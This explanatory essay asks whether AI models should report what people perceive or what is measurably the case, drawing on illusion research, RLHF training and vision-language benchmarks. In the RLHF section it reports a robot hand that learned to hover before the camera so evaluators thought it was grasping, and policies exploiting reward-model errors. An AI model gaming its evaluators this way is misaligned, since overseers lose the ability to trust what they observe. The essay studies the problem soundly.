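# Should AI report what people perceive or what is the case?

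## How human judgement parts from fact, and how it trains models

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two circles are the same size, but the one surrounded by small circles looks bigger than the one surrounded by large circles. Suppose someone uploads the drawing to an AI model and asks which of the two middle circles is bigger. The model could answer that they are the same size, which a ruler would confirm. Or it could pick the one surrounded by small circles, the answer most people would give by eye and probably the one the asker has in mind.

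The problem extends well beyond drawings, because today's language models learn much of their behaviour from human judgements. A model first learns from text written mostly by people, and its developers then train it to give the kinds of answers that people prefer when they compare them. When those judgements err predictably, a model can learn to repeat, correct or exploit the error. Which of these it learns depends largely on the kind of error and where it enters the training.

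### Misperception, noise and taste

*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) defines an illusion as a mismatch between a thing's physical properties and how people perceive it. Misperception is a broader term for any systematic error, in seeing or judging, that most people make in the same direction. Calling something an error requires a ground truth, which is what is actually the case, as determined by measurement, proof or the eventual outcome.

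In *Specific visual expertise reduces susceptibility to visual illusions*, Wincza, Hartley and colleagues (2025) tested 107 students and 44 specialists in reading medical images on pairs of circles that differed in size by between 2% and 18%, with the rings around them arranged to mislead. The students picked the larger circle 29% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. People can detect a 2% difference when there are no rings, so coarse eyesight cannot be the reason. Telling people how an illusion works does not help much, because they still see it.

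The specialists probably weren't guessing, even though they scored 49%, because their accuracy rose with the size of the difference. The average combines pairs that fooled them with pairs that did not. Wincza and colleagues suggest that years of checking impressions against on-screen calipers may have trained the specialists to ignore the surroundings. If so, steady feedback from measurement can reduce a misperception, though the specialists were still far from free of it.

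Asking more people reduces random error but makes a misperception worse, because the wrong answer gets a larger majority. If eleven people judge a pair of circles independently, each with a 71% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. If each person's chance is only 29%, as it was for the students, the majority will be right about 7% of the time.

Labellers, the people paid to judge model outputs for use in training, also differ in taste. If one likes a terse summary and another likes a chatty one, neither has made a mistake, because there is no fact to get wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes human feedback as "noisy, subjective, and heterogeneous". Noise is random error, and the other two words mostly cover taste. A misperception, which is neither, comes closer to what the survey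 elsewhere calls "potentially biased observations". A shared misperception causes problems for anyone working with the data because it looks like agreement between labellers.

### What settles the matter in each kind of case

When an illusion makes two equal circles look different in size, a ruler can settle whether they are. Nobody who measures them keeps claiming that they differ, even though they still look different.

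Base-rate neglect needs a different standard, probability theory, because no instrument measures the probability being judged. A base rate is how common something is before anyone considers the evidence about a particular case, and people tend to ignore it once they have a description to go on. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under uncertainty*, report that people who read short personality sketches gave essentially the same probability that the person was an engineer whether they believed the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or the reverse. Two people may disagree about how strongly a sketch suggests an engineer, and probability theory will not settle that. But once they agree on that and on the make-up of the group, the theory gives one answer, which differs between the two groups unless the sketch is conclusive. This ground truth is no less firm for depending on those inputs.

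Framing effects, in which people respond differently to equivalent descriptions (frames) of the same facts, are a harder case. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), 72% of one group chose a disease-control programme described as certain to save 200 people out of 600, while only 22% of another group chose the same programme when it was described as leaving 400 people to die. The two groups cannot both be following one stable preference, and it is unclear which of them, if either, chose correctly.

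The 1981 paper compares the effect of framing on choices to a walk in the mountains. If the relative height of two peaks seems to change as the walker moves, some of those impressions must be false. The walker may not be able to tell which, but a surveyor could. Tversky and Kahneman write that choices lack "objective standards such as the true height of mountains", and that in the disease problem "it is not obvious which preferences should be abandoned".

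Most decision theorists hold that a preference should not depend on how the outcome is described, so anyone whose preference reverses with the description has made a mistake. Bermúdez, in *Against extensionality* (2022), disputes this for some cases. A person may know that two descriptions fit the same act and still value it differently under each. Aeschylus's Agamemnon sees the death of his daughter both as obedience to a goddess and as murder, and Bermúdez thinks it can be reasonable to respond to both aspects. This defence applies to few laboratory cases, because people in experiments typically don't notice that the two descriptions match, and they go back on their choices when someone points it out. But even if the people in the disease experiment did make a mistake, neither work identifies the programme they should have chosen, and a model that must recommend one has no independent measure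 to check its answer against.

### Why people misperceive

Both the eye and quick judgement rely on rules of thumb that usually work. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article uses the example of judging distance. Nearby objects tend to look sharper than distant ones, so the visual system uses sharpness to estimate distance. People therefore overestimate distances on hazy days, when everything looks blurred, and underestimate them on very clear days. They explain base-rate neglect in a similar way. People judge how likely someone is to be an engineer by how much a sketch of that person resembles an engineer. Resemblance is often a decent guide, but it doesn't depend on how many engineers are in the group the person was drawn from.

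Many vision researchers go further and hold that illusions are good inferences from poor data. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics. The visual system combines what reaches the eye with a prior, an expectation about what the world is usually like, and relies more on the prior when the evidence is weak. The review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* describes a well-studied example, the expectation that objects stand still or move slowly. A model of vision with this prior is more accurate on natural scenes, on average, than a model without it, and it also reproduces a series of known motion illusions.

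*A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion* (Kemp, Xu and Cropper, 2026) uses the view to make a numerical prediction. People who stand at night with their backs to a lighthouse sometimes see its beams as coming from a second lighthouse far in front of them. A beam in a dark sky carries almost no information about distance, so on this account the visual system falls back on distances typical of outdoor scenes, which a laser scanner had measured in 76 places. Those distances are too short for a lighthouse beam. The observer therefore underestimates how far away the remote end of the beam is, and so how fast it is moving, and mistakes this seemingly slow end for the source. For a lighthouse 30 metres tall, the calculation predicts that the illusion starts about 67 metres from the tower.

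Thirty people in virtual-reality headsets then located the point, at a median distance of 75 metres by one method and 112.5 by another. Earlier reports of the illusion had come from one and four kilometres away, so predicting a point this close counts in the theory's favour. The prediction of 67 metres is less exact than it looks, since other reasonable modelling choices gave 54 or 120. A further prediction, that a level beam seen from the side would seem to lean towards the viewer, was not supported.

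Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained small artificial neural networks to work out how much light surfaces reflect in synthetic scenes with uneven lighting. The training used no human judgements. The networks became good at the task, but they also made systematic errors like those that people make about lightness. So a machine can develop something like a human illusion by learning to interpret ambiguous images, without copying it from people.

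Some illusions are hard for the Bayesian view to explain. When two objects weigh the same, the one that appears to be made of denser material feels lighter, whereas it should feel heavier if the brain blended its expectation with the evidence. Researchers called such cases "anti-Bayesian". *The material-weight illusion is a Bayes-optimal percept under competing density priors* offers a Bayesian account of this illusion by supposing several competing priors. That may be right, but a theory becomes harder to refute if its defenders can add priors whenever a percept contradicts it. The Ebbinghaus illusion has no agreed explanation. *Effects of short-term inpatient treatment on sensitivity to a size contrast illusion* includes one proposal, that large surrounding circles suggest a group close to the viewer, and a close object must be smaller than a distant one that fills the same area of the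 retina. *Effects of cortical distance on the Ebbinghaus and Delboeuf illusions* reports the objection that "size contrast", the usual label, only describes the effect.

The perceived answer about the circles is a sensible guess from what reaches the eye, but it is still wrong, and a program that can count pixels has better data for that question than the eye does. Still, the fact that the guess is sensible suggests some caution about treating every misperception as a defect. Yang and colleagues give the example of Mach bands, an illusion that exaggerates the contrast where light meets dark. It distorts the image, but it helps radiologists see the boundary between two tissues.

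### How human judgements train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers give the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust it to get better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The text contains writers' mistakes, such as confident misjudgements of risk and arguments that leave out the base rate, as well as textbooks that explain and correct these errors. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) traces 32 cognitive biases in language models to their origin. The study finetuned the same pretrained models on the same data with different random seeds to measure the effect of chance, then separated the influence of pretraining from that of the finetuning data. It found that the biases arise in pretraining and that finetuning then shifts them.

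After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore finetune it on demonstrations, prompts paired with good answers, many of them written by people. A writer who trusts their impression of the Ebbinghaus drawing will write the wrong answer, and the model will learn to imitate it.

Writing ideal answers is slow, and comparing two answers is much easier, so most of the human signal in the next stage comes as preference labels, which record that a person preferred one output to another. Liu and colleagues give an example in which two models were asked who the South African president was. One replied only "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The labeller preferred the longer reply, but the label does not record why. The labeller may have known the right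 name, liked the courtesy or mistaken length for care. Similarly, a labeller who glances at the drawing of the circles and sees one as bigger will mark down the model that called them equal, and the resulting label will look exactly like one based on sound judgement.

Developers then use the labels to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an output. They usually build it from a pretrained language model by replacing the last layer with one that produces a single number, and they adjust it until preferred outputs tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early account of the method, describes the goal as finding the reward function that "best explains the human's judgments". This is a different goal from finding the truth about what the human was judging. With more labels, random errors average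 out, but the model also predicts people's mistaken preferences more precisely.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the name for this whole procedure, and its last stage puts the reward model to use. The model in training, now called the policy because it amounts to a rule for choosing outputs, produces answers; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left alone, this can end badly, since the policy may find outputs that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty, and the quantity that the algorithm maximises is roughly

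average reward − τ × divergence from the reference model

where the reference model is usually the policy as it stood before this stage, the divergence measures how far the probabilities of its answers have shifted, and τ sets how much the shift costs. The penalty limits how far the policy can drift in pursuit of a flawed score. It has no bearing on which answers are true, and if the reference model already called one circle bigger, the penalty helps to keep it that way.

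Here the policy can exploit a human error instead of just copying it. In the 2017 work, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it. OpenAI concluded that the algorithm is "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

Practice is now more varied than this outline. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that developers rarely run the stages only once and keep updating the preference data and reward models, so an error that survives one round can shape the answers that labellers compare in the next. Developers also often replace labellers with other models, which is cheaper at scale but may pass on the judging model's biases. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLHF as one part of a longer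 process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from checking the answer rather than from a model of what people like. Such a check is possible for a drawing with known measurements or a probability problem with stated inputs. It is not possible for the choice between the two disease programmes, where human preference, including any effect of the wording, may be the only signal available.

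An error can also enter at the last step, when the answer is shown to the user, even if every earlier step went well. In the disease problem, wording alone caused the swing from 72% to 22%, and every number was correct in both versions. A true answer can also contradict what the user misperceives. When the model correctly says that the circles are equal, the user may look at the drawing again, still see them as unequal, and trust the model a little less.

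## What a model could be asked to report

Before training a model to handle drawings like the Ebbinghaus circles, developers have to decide what counts as a good answer. The model could report the fact, what people would judge by eye, or what they would judge after measuring or thinking it over. It could also give whatever answer leaves the user with a true belief, or report both the fact and the appearance.

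The table applies these five rules to the question "which circle is bigger?" for two versions of the drawing. In the first, the middle circles are equal. In the second, the middle circle surrounded by large ones is 2% bigger, though most people would probably pick the other middle circle.

| Rule | Answer when the circles are equal | Answer when the circle among the large ones is 2% bigger |
|---|---|---|
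| Report the fact | "They are the same size." | "The one among the large circles." |
| Report what people would judge by eye | "The one among the small circles." | "The one among the small circles." |
| Report what people would judge after measuring or reflecting | "They are the same size." | "The one among the large circles", if their ruler can show it |
| Say whatever leaves the user with a true belief | Whatever gets this user to believe that they are equal | Whatever gets this user to believe that the one among the large circles is bigger |
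| Report both | "The same size, though the one among the small circles looks bigger." | "The one among the large circles, though it looks smaller." |

The case for reporting the fact is the simplest, because anyone with a ruler can check the answer, and it stays the same whoever asks and whatever they expect to hear. OpenAI takes this approach to factual questions in its Model Spec, a public document on how it wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) asked for evidence-based answers to questions such as whether the Earth is flat, and said that the facts in an answer should not change with the phrasing of the question. A user who writes "the left one's bigger, isn't it?" should therefore get the same measurement as one who asks neutrally. The main difficulty is that a question does not always make clear which fact it is about.

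### Image, scene and appearance

*Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?* (Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues, 2025) discusses a picture of several cars at different depths, each covering the same area of the image. The right answer to "Which car is the largest?" depends on what the question is about.

If the question is about the image, the cars are all the same size. If it is about the scene that the image depicts, the farthest car is the largest. This follows from the geometry of a simple camera, in which

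height in the image = constant × real height ÷ distance

so a car three times as far away as another must be three times as tall to reach the same height in the image. And if the question is about appearance, the answer is again the farthest car, which looks bigger than the others even to someone who knows that they cover equal areas.

An earlier benchmark accepted only "all the cars are the same size". Shinozaki and colleagues object that a model could be marked wrong for correctly answering the question about the scene. But accepting "the farthest one" could give credit to a model that fell for the illusion, because the farthest car is the largest in the scene and also looks the largest. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the real sizes.

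To solve this problem, they used flat, abstract shapes, which depict no scene, and asked two separate questions about each drawing. "Which red circle is bigger?" asks about an actual feature, one the image has. "Which red circle appears bigger?" asks about an apparent feature, one the image seems to people to have. Each question has its own right answer. Most people see the circle among the small ones as bigger, which is a fact a researcher can establish by asking them. A model that reports facts can therefore also report appearances when the question is about them. The five rules conflict only when the question doesn't specify which kind of feature it is about.

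Ordinary English fairly often leaves open whether a question is about how things look or how they are. A pupil who asks which circle is bigger probably wants the measurement. A designer who asks the same thing about two icons may want to know whether they will look matched on the screen, and may leave them looking mismatched if told they are equal. OpenAI's 2025 guidance for ambiguous requests in general was to weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the nuisance of a question. If a user asks for popular colleges in Rochester, the model should assume the city in New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for the roster of "the giants", which could mean any of three teams, it may do better to ask. The question about size seems closer to the Rochester case, since the model can answer "the same size, measured on the page", which makes its assumption clear in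 four words and lets the designer correct it.

### Tasks where human perception is the target

An image compression program saves space by discarding detail, and it should discard detail that people won't miss. Counting changed pixels is a poor way to judge this. Shifting a photograph of grass sideways by one pixel changes nearly every value in the file, but people don't notice. They do notice when the eyes in a portrait are blurred, even though few values change. Engineers therefore fit measures of image similarity or quality to human judgements, for example to records of which of two altered pictures people found closer to the original. A measure of similarity is wrong if it doesn't match people's judgements of what looks similar.

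Yang and colleagues mention other uses. Traffic engineers paint converging lines on a road so that drivers feel they are going faster and slow down. An engineer testing such markings on a model needs it to report the speed a driver would perceive, not the true speed. In court, a witness may have misjudged a distance or the lighting, so a lawyer may want to know what a person in the witness's position would have seen.

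The same goes for researchers who use models to simulate participants in an experiment. If the wording of the disease problem didn't affect how often simulated participants chose each programme, they would be more consistent than real people, and the simulation would be bad.

Yang and colleagues describe work from 2021 in which Kubota and others trained networks on illusion images labelled with people's responses, so the training rewarded matching human perception rather than the physical measurements. The networks came close to the human judgements, and in some cases showed a stronger illusion than people do.

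People's judgments can be hard to predict, even for a famous illusion. Shinozaki and colleagues checked their drawings on 52 people. One drawing showed the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal lines lie between converging rails and the line nearer the point where the rails meet usually looks longer. Only 28.9% of the participants saw a difference in this version, and the researchers dropped it from the test. A model that relied on textbook descriptions of the illusion would have misreported how the drawing looked to most of the participants.

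"What people would judge" can also mean how a thing looks to them or what they conclude about it. The participants answered both questions about each illusion. The most common answers were right about both the apparent and the actual feature on 62.5% of the images. The most common answer about the actual feature was wrong on the other 37.5%, most often where the illusion involved colour. The researchers did not ask who already knew the illusions, so some of the correct answers may have come from memory. Still, a model told to report human judgement would give different answers depending on which meaning its developers intended.

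The most common answer is a reasonable standard for marking a test, but a simulation also needs to include minority answers. The students Wincza and colleagues tested sometimes picked the larger circle, which a simulated student who always gave the majority answer would never do.

In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) measured how closely models reproduce human mistakes in naming the objects in distorted photographs. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because two observers can both score 80% and fail on different pictures. The researchers therefore also measured error consistency, which is the extent to which two observers fail on the same pictures, and misclassification agreement, which is how often they give the same wrong name when both are wrong.

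They also needed a common scale of difficulty, since a setting of 40 on a blurring filter has no counterpart on a filter that reduces contrast. They took the scale from people's accuracy:

Δ = (average score on distorted pictures − average score on clear pictures) ÷ standard deviation of scores on clear pictures

The score is the logit of accuracy, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the proportion of pictures a person named correctly. A Δ of −2 means people did two standard deviations worse than on clear pictures, whatever the distortion was.

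People's errors overlapped more with other people's than with any model's. Models that combine vision and language were the most consistently human-like. Several models came close to the human level of misclassification agreement when the distortion was mild. Only four people took part at each level of each distortion, so the individual comparisons are rough. Under the most severe distortions, people did no better than chance and their errors overlapped much less. A model would have hardly any shared human judgement to report in those cases, and it would be making up any confident account of what "people" see.

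### Following "the larger red circle"

A model may need information about how things look to people even when its task has nothing to do with perception. Suppose a user looks at two red circles of equal size in an Ebbinghaus drawing and asks the model to colour the larger one blue. A model with only the measurements would have to refuse or guess, while a person looking at the drawing would know straight away which circle to colour.

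Shinozaki and colleagues argue that a model with a human-like susceptibility to illusions could better understand instructions such as "the larger red circle". They add that the model doesn't need this susceptibility if it knows how the drawing looks to people.

It is also better for a model to predict the human error than to make it. A model with only the human impression can colour the circle the person means, but it cannot give the correct sizes or point out that the instruction rests on a mistake. A model that keeps the measured sizes separate from a prediction of human perception can do all three. Similarly, someone with ordinary colour vision can learn which jumper a colour-blind friend means by "the brown one" and still see that it is green.

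A shared error would also have to be about the same size in the network as in people, and it may not be, because some networks exaggerated illusions. Suppose the surrounding circles shift the apparent sizes by 10% for people and by 20% for a network, and the circle among the large ones is really 15% bigger. People will still see that circle as the bigger one, but the network will colour the wrong circle.

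A separate model of human vision can be wrong about the strength of an illusion too, but developers can correct it with new data from people without changing what the system reports about the drawing itself. They can also adjust it to the viewer. The surrounding circles misled medical imaging specialists less than they misled students, so "the larger one" may refer to different circles depending on who is speaking.

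### What people would judge after measuring or reflecting

People generally accept what a ruler shows about the circles. Reporting what they would judge after measuring is attractive because the model then corrects them by a standard they already hold. The rule also applies to questions that no instrument can settle. Someone choosing between the disease programmes could compare the two wordings and think again, and their final choice would have some claim to be their considered view.

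On questions of measurement, the rule nearly always gives the same answer as reporting the fact, and when the answers differ, the rule's is worse. If two circles 200 and 201 pixels wide are printed so that the smaller is 50 millimetres across, the larger will be 50.25 millimetres across, and an ordinary ruler will not show the difference. People who measured the circles would call them equal, while a program that counts pixels would correctly report that one is larger.

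Choices raise a more serious difficulty, because the person has not yet reflected on them. Their conclusion may depend on which wording they reconsider first, how long they spend and who advises them. The model would have to guess that conclusion and present its guess as the person's own view.

OpenAI addressed this problem when it replaced the 2025 guidance with a new edition, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new edition is organised around five values, including honesty, faithfulness to human intent and support for human agency. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage on reflection. OpenAI wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, the model can point out that someone about to send an angry email might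 regret it later, but it should not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision already made. OpenAI reasons that a model that privately decides what someone really wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs.

The model may use a prediction of what a person would conclude on reflection to choose what to bring up, but may not act as if the person had already agreed. This restriction hardly matters for the circles, because predicting a ruler measurement takes no decision away from anyone. It matters a great deal for the disease programmes, where the model could show the user both wordings but may not tell them which programme they "really" prefer.

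### True statements and true beliefs

A user who is told that the two middle circles are equal but doesn't believe it has learned nothing about them, which is a good reason to judge an answer by the belief it produces. A model trained by that standard might suggest covering the surrounding circles, or laying one middle circle over the other, so that the user could see that they match.

The rule favours a false report when it would leave the user with a more accurate belief. Suppose one circle is 10% bigger than the other, and the user habitually halves any difference the model reports. If the model reports the true figure, the user will believe 5%, but if it reports 20%, the user will correctly believe 10%. This depends on a good guess about the user's habits, and anyone who took the 20% at face value would be badly misled. Users who found out about the exaggeration would discount the figures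 further, and the model would have to exaggerate more to compensate.

In its 2025 guidance, OpenAI also cared about what users end up believing, but it did not accept falsehood as a way to shape those beliefs. By default, the model was not to mislead people with untrue statements or by "deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding". It was also not to tell white lies, such as assuring a user who has cheated on a girlfriend that she will eventually forgive it. Together, these rules limit the model to true statements that do not mislead. "They are the same size" is an acceptable answer for the pupil, but it may leave out what matters most to the designer.

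These were defaults, and an explicit instruction could override them. OpenAI approved of a model inventing government statistics for a satirical article, since the user did not expect them to be true. By the same reasoning, a model could play a naive viewer in a psychology lesson and call one circle bigger. OpenAI also considered it acceptable for a company's chatbot to tell a user that it wasn't sure which model it ran on, if the company had told it to hide this. That example is harder to reconcile with a concern for what users believe, because the user plainly expected a true answer.

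Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises honesty and transparency in the 2026 edition of the spec as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is a standard of honesty, which is different from accuracy. If training has taught a model that one of two equal circles is bigger, the model can say so honestly and still be wrong. A developer who adopts the standard still has to decide whether to train the model to report the fact or the human judgement.

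Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice, but complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Mowshowitz also contrasted OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in the constitution Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. An evaluator can check a single answer against a rule about misleading omissions more easily than against a standard of character, though a standard of character may give more guidance in situations that no rule anticipated.

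Published standards also describe an aim that models may not meet. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's caveat that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Reporting both

The answer "the same size, though the one among the small circles looks bigger" is accurate and useful to both the pupil and the designer. It also explains to users why the model's answer differs from what they see, which gives them less reason to distrust the model. When the question doesn't make clear what the user wants and there is room for a full sentence, this seems the best default of the five.

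Often a model can't report both the measured size and the apparent size. A form may have only one box for size, and a robot told to pick up the larger part has to reach for one of them. The developer must then choose, and the measured size is usually safer because what happens next depends on the part's real size. The exceptions are jobs like the designer's, where the result has to look right.

In most pictures the actual and apparent features are the same, so a remark about appearance would be unnecessary. The model therefore has to recognise when they differ, which takes the same knowledge of human vision as following "the larger red circle". A model that reports both can also be wrong about either. With the Ponzo drawing that misled few people, it could have given the lengths correctly but been wrong about how they looked to most viewers. A worse mistake is to recognise the layout of a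 famous illusion and call the circles equal when one really is bigger, because this would talk a user who had judged the drawing correctly by eye out of the right answer.

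## Optical illusions and what vision-language models say about them

Vision-language models take in pictures as well as text and reply in words. An early finding was that larger models agreed more often with human misperception. *Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested twelve versions of four models on pairs of pictures. In the first picture, two balls had the same colour and looked the same. In the second, they still had the same colour, but the surroundings made them look different. The researchers counted a model as humanlike if it answered "same" and then "different", and as free of the illusion if it answered "same" both times. They set aside any other pattern, because if a model can't match two identical balls without distractions, its answer about the second picture isn't evidence about illusions.

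On average, 15.6% of the answers were humanlike and 35.4% were free of the illusion, so the models failed the basic comparison about half the time. The humanlike share tended to grow with model size. In another task, the models had to draw a box around the object described by a phrase such as "the smaller orange ball", when the two balls were the same size. In 44.5% of cases, the largest version of one model, Unified-IO, chose the object that people would choose in both the original picture and a flipped copy.

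Zhang and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at picking up patterns in data that people produced while experiencing illusions. The evidence for this trend was fairly weak. Only two of the models came in enough sizes (four each) to calculate a correlation, and nobody outside the research team had checked that the illusions worked on people.

The paper called the larger models "more susceptible to visual illusions", but that finding is hard to interpret. The question about the balls did not specify whether it was about the pixels or about how the balls look. A model that answered "different" may have misjudged the colours, or it may have described their appearance correctly. Some other questions asked which ball "looks blue", and for those the humanlike answer was correct. A rising humanlike score could therefore mean that larger models see less accurately, or that they understand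 people better.

### Famous drawings without the trick

A model might also answer without comparing anything in the picture. The Ebbinghaus drawing is famous, and text accompanying it usually explains that the two middle circles are equal. Ullman (2024) tested for this in *The Illusion-Illusion* with pictures that resemble well-known illusions but contain no trick, such as circles that really do differ in size. Many models still called them illusions. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) describes one case based on the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. Ullman's lines differed in length, but the models still reported an optical illusion.

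Ullman had no human participants and interpreted the models' free-form answers by himself. Shinozaki and colleagues asked both people and models separate questions about actual and apparent features, with fixed answer options. Their final set had 112 images covering 14 types of illusion. In the 28 genuine illusions, the actual and apparent features differ. The 28 fake illusions keep the misleading surroundings, but the circles or lines actually differ in the way they appear to. The other 56 images are controls without the surroundings. The 52 participants judged a representative selection of the images.

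On the genuine illusions, OpenAI's GPT-4o got both features right 75.0% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 scored 60.7%, or up to 71.4% with more elaborate prompts, and two versions of the open model LLaVA-NeXT never scored above 11%. The comparison with people is only rough, because the human figure is based on the most common answers rather than those of a typical participant, and because dropping the Ponzo drawing guaranteed people a perfect score on appearance.

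The fake illusions reversed the ranking. Shinozaki and colleagues looked only at the fakes whose genuine twin a model had got fully right. GPT-4o got both features right on three of its 21 fakes (14.3%), and Claude 3.5 on none of its 17. The most common human answers were right on all the fakes. In most of its failures, GPT-4o correctly reported which circle looked bigger but then said the two were really the same size, as it had for the genuine drawing.

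The models may have recognised the Ebbinghaus layout and repeated what they had learned about it. The controls support this for GPT-4o, whose score rose from 14.3% to 52.4% when the researchers removed the surroundings and left the real difference in place. But it still got almost half of these drawings wrong, even though they had no famous layout to recognise. Claude 3.5 scored only 11.8% on the controls, so recall explains little of its failure. It may have been poor at seeing differences in plain abstract shapes, or inclined to answer "the same" whenever it was unsure.

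### Recall or poor eyesight

In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, a paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes on a larger scale. They tested 15 models from 2025 on 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. They made altered versions of each classic drawing in which the right answer flips, for example by making two equal lines unequal. They also made controls by removing the misleading surroundings from copies of both the classic and the altered drawings.

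The models answered two opposite questions about every drawing, such as whether the lines are the same length and whether they are different lengths, and got credit only if both answers were right. With only one question, a model could score well just by favouring "yes" or "no". The smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, gave the same answer to both questions nearly half the time.

| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Classic control | Altered control | Illusion multiplier |
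|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72% | 4.45% | 96.55% | 52.24% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.52% | 20.90% | 92.07% | 50.17% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93% | 27.55% | 88.97% | 49.17% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52% | 50.66% | 83.79% | 61.55% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.41% | 14.07% | 74.48% | 10.72% | 0.13 |

GPT-5 was almost perfect on the classic illusions and almost always wrong on the altered ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well on each. Both models averaged 48.09% overall, so the average alone would not have shown this difference.

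The last column compares how much the alteration changes a model's accuracy with and without the misleading surroundings:

illusion multiplier = |classic illusion − altered illusion| ÷ |classic control − altered control|

For GPT-5 the multiplier is 87.27 ÷ 44.31, or 1.97. Its accuracy dropped on the controls too, but the surroundings nearly doubled the drop. Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory of the famous drawings overrides what is in the picture. They describe memory and perception as competing in Claude Opus 4.1, whose multiplier is close to 1, and attribute the Qwen models' low multipliers to weak vision.

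The multiplier is informative only alongside the four accuracies, because it doesn't show the direction of the change. Haiku 4.5 and the small Qwen model both have low multipliers, but for different reasons. Qwen could rarely detect an altered drawing even without the surroundings. Haiku detected most of them, and the surroundings lowered its accuracy mainly on the classic drawings, by 38 percentage points. That is roughly what would happen if the surroundings made equal lines look unequal to Haiku, as they do to people. The surroundings lowered Opus 4.1's accuracy by about 21 points on both classic and altered drawings, so its multiplier is near 1.

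The differences between developers also depended on the kind of illusion. On altered drawings, the surroundings lowered the accuracy of Anthropic's models by an average of 25.8 points for length illusions but only 2.1 for colour illusions. For OpenAI's models, the drop was 33.1 points for length and 31.2 for orientation. The Qwen models' accuracy fell by almost nothing for length, though it was lower to begin with.

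GPT-5's accuracy stayed between 0% and 5% as the alterations grew, even when they were large enough for people to notice about 95% of the time. On the controls, its accuracy fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations grew, although bigger differences should be easier to see. The controls are therefore an imperfect measure of what the model can see.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5 gained 64 points on the altered drawings and lost 84 on the classic ones. The researchers interpret this as a switch from recall to visual analysis, but a model that was comparing sizes carefully would also have got the classic drawings right. The instruction may have made GPT-5 susceptible to the illusions, or just moved it from calling nearly everything equal to calling nearly everything different. Adding alignment marks or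 a measuring grid to the pictures improved accuracy on the classic drawings for 13 of the 15 models but reduced it on the altered ones for 12. If the models were measuring, a grid should have helped on both kinds of drawing.

Poor eyesight may still explain some errors, even in recent models. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) contains 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly, on tasks such as counting objects and following lines. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of them in at least one of three tries, and 27.5% of the counting questions. The researchers had removed questions that were already easy for models, so these scores understate how well the models see in general. But they show that a model may fail on an altered drawing for reasons unrelated to illusions.

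### Colours that are not in the pixels

Recall is a weaker explanation when the picture is new. Scientific American's *What Does an AI Do When It Sees an Optical Illusion?* describes an informal test by the computer engineer Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who put a blue filter over a photograph of sashimi. The fish still looks pink to people because the visual system discounts the tint of the light. GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, also called it pink. The photograph had never been online, so the model could not have learned the answer for it in training. Its answer may have come from the usual colour of sashimi or from the rest of the scene, much as people's judgments do.

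Whether "pink" is a mistake depends on whether the question is about the fish or the pixels. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) asked about pixel values and human perception separately in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*. In one of their pictures, an athlete's uniform looks red although the image contains no red pixels. The uniform's pixels are grey and yellowish green, and the filter over the whole scene leads people to see red. The collection has 19,000 images, half of them illusions. The researchers had 241 participants, and kept a picture as an illusion only if it fooled most of the five who judged it.

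Researchers first trained several open models to compare colours in ordinary pictures, so that a wrong answer would be less likely to reflect a lack of basic skill. The models then did well on pictures without an illusion and much worse on the illusions. Specifying whether the answer should describe the pixels or human perception made little difference. When asked for pixel values in contrast illusions, LLaVA-1.5 gave the pixel answer 35.4% of the time and the human answer 41.2%. When asked about human perception, it gave the human answer 37.4% of the time.

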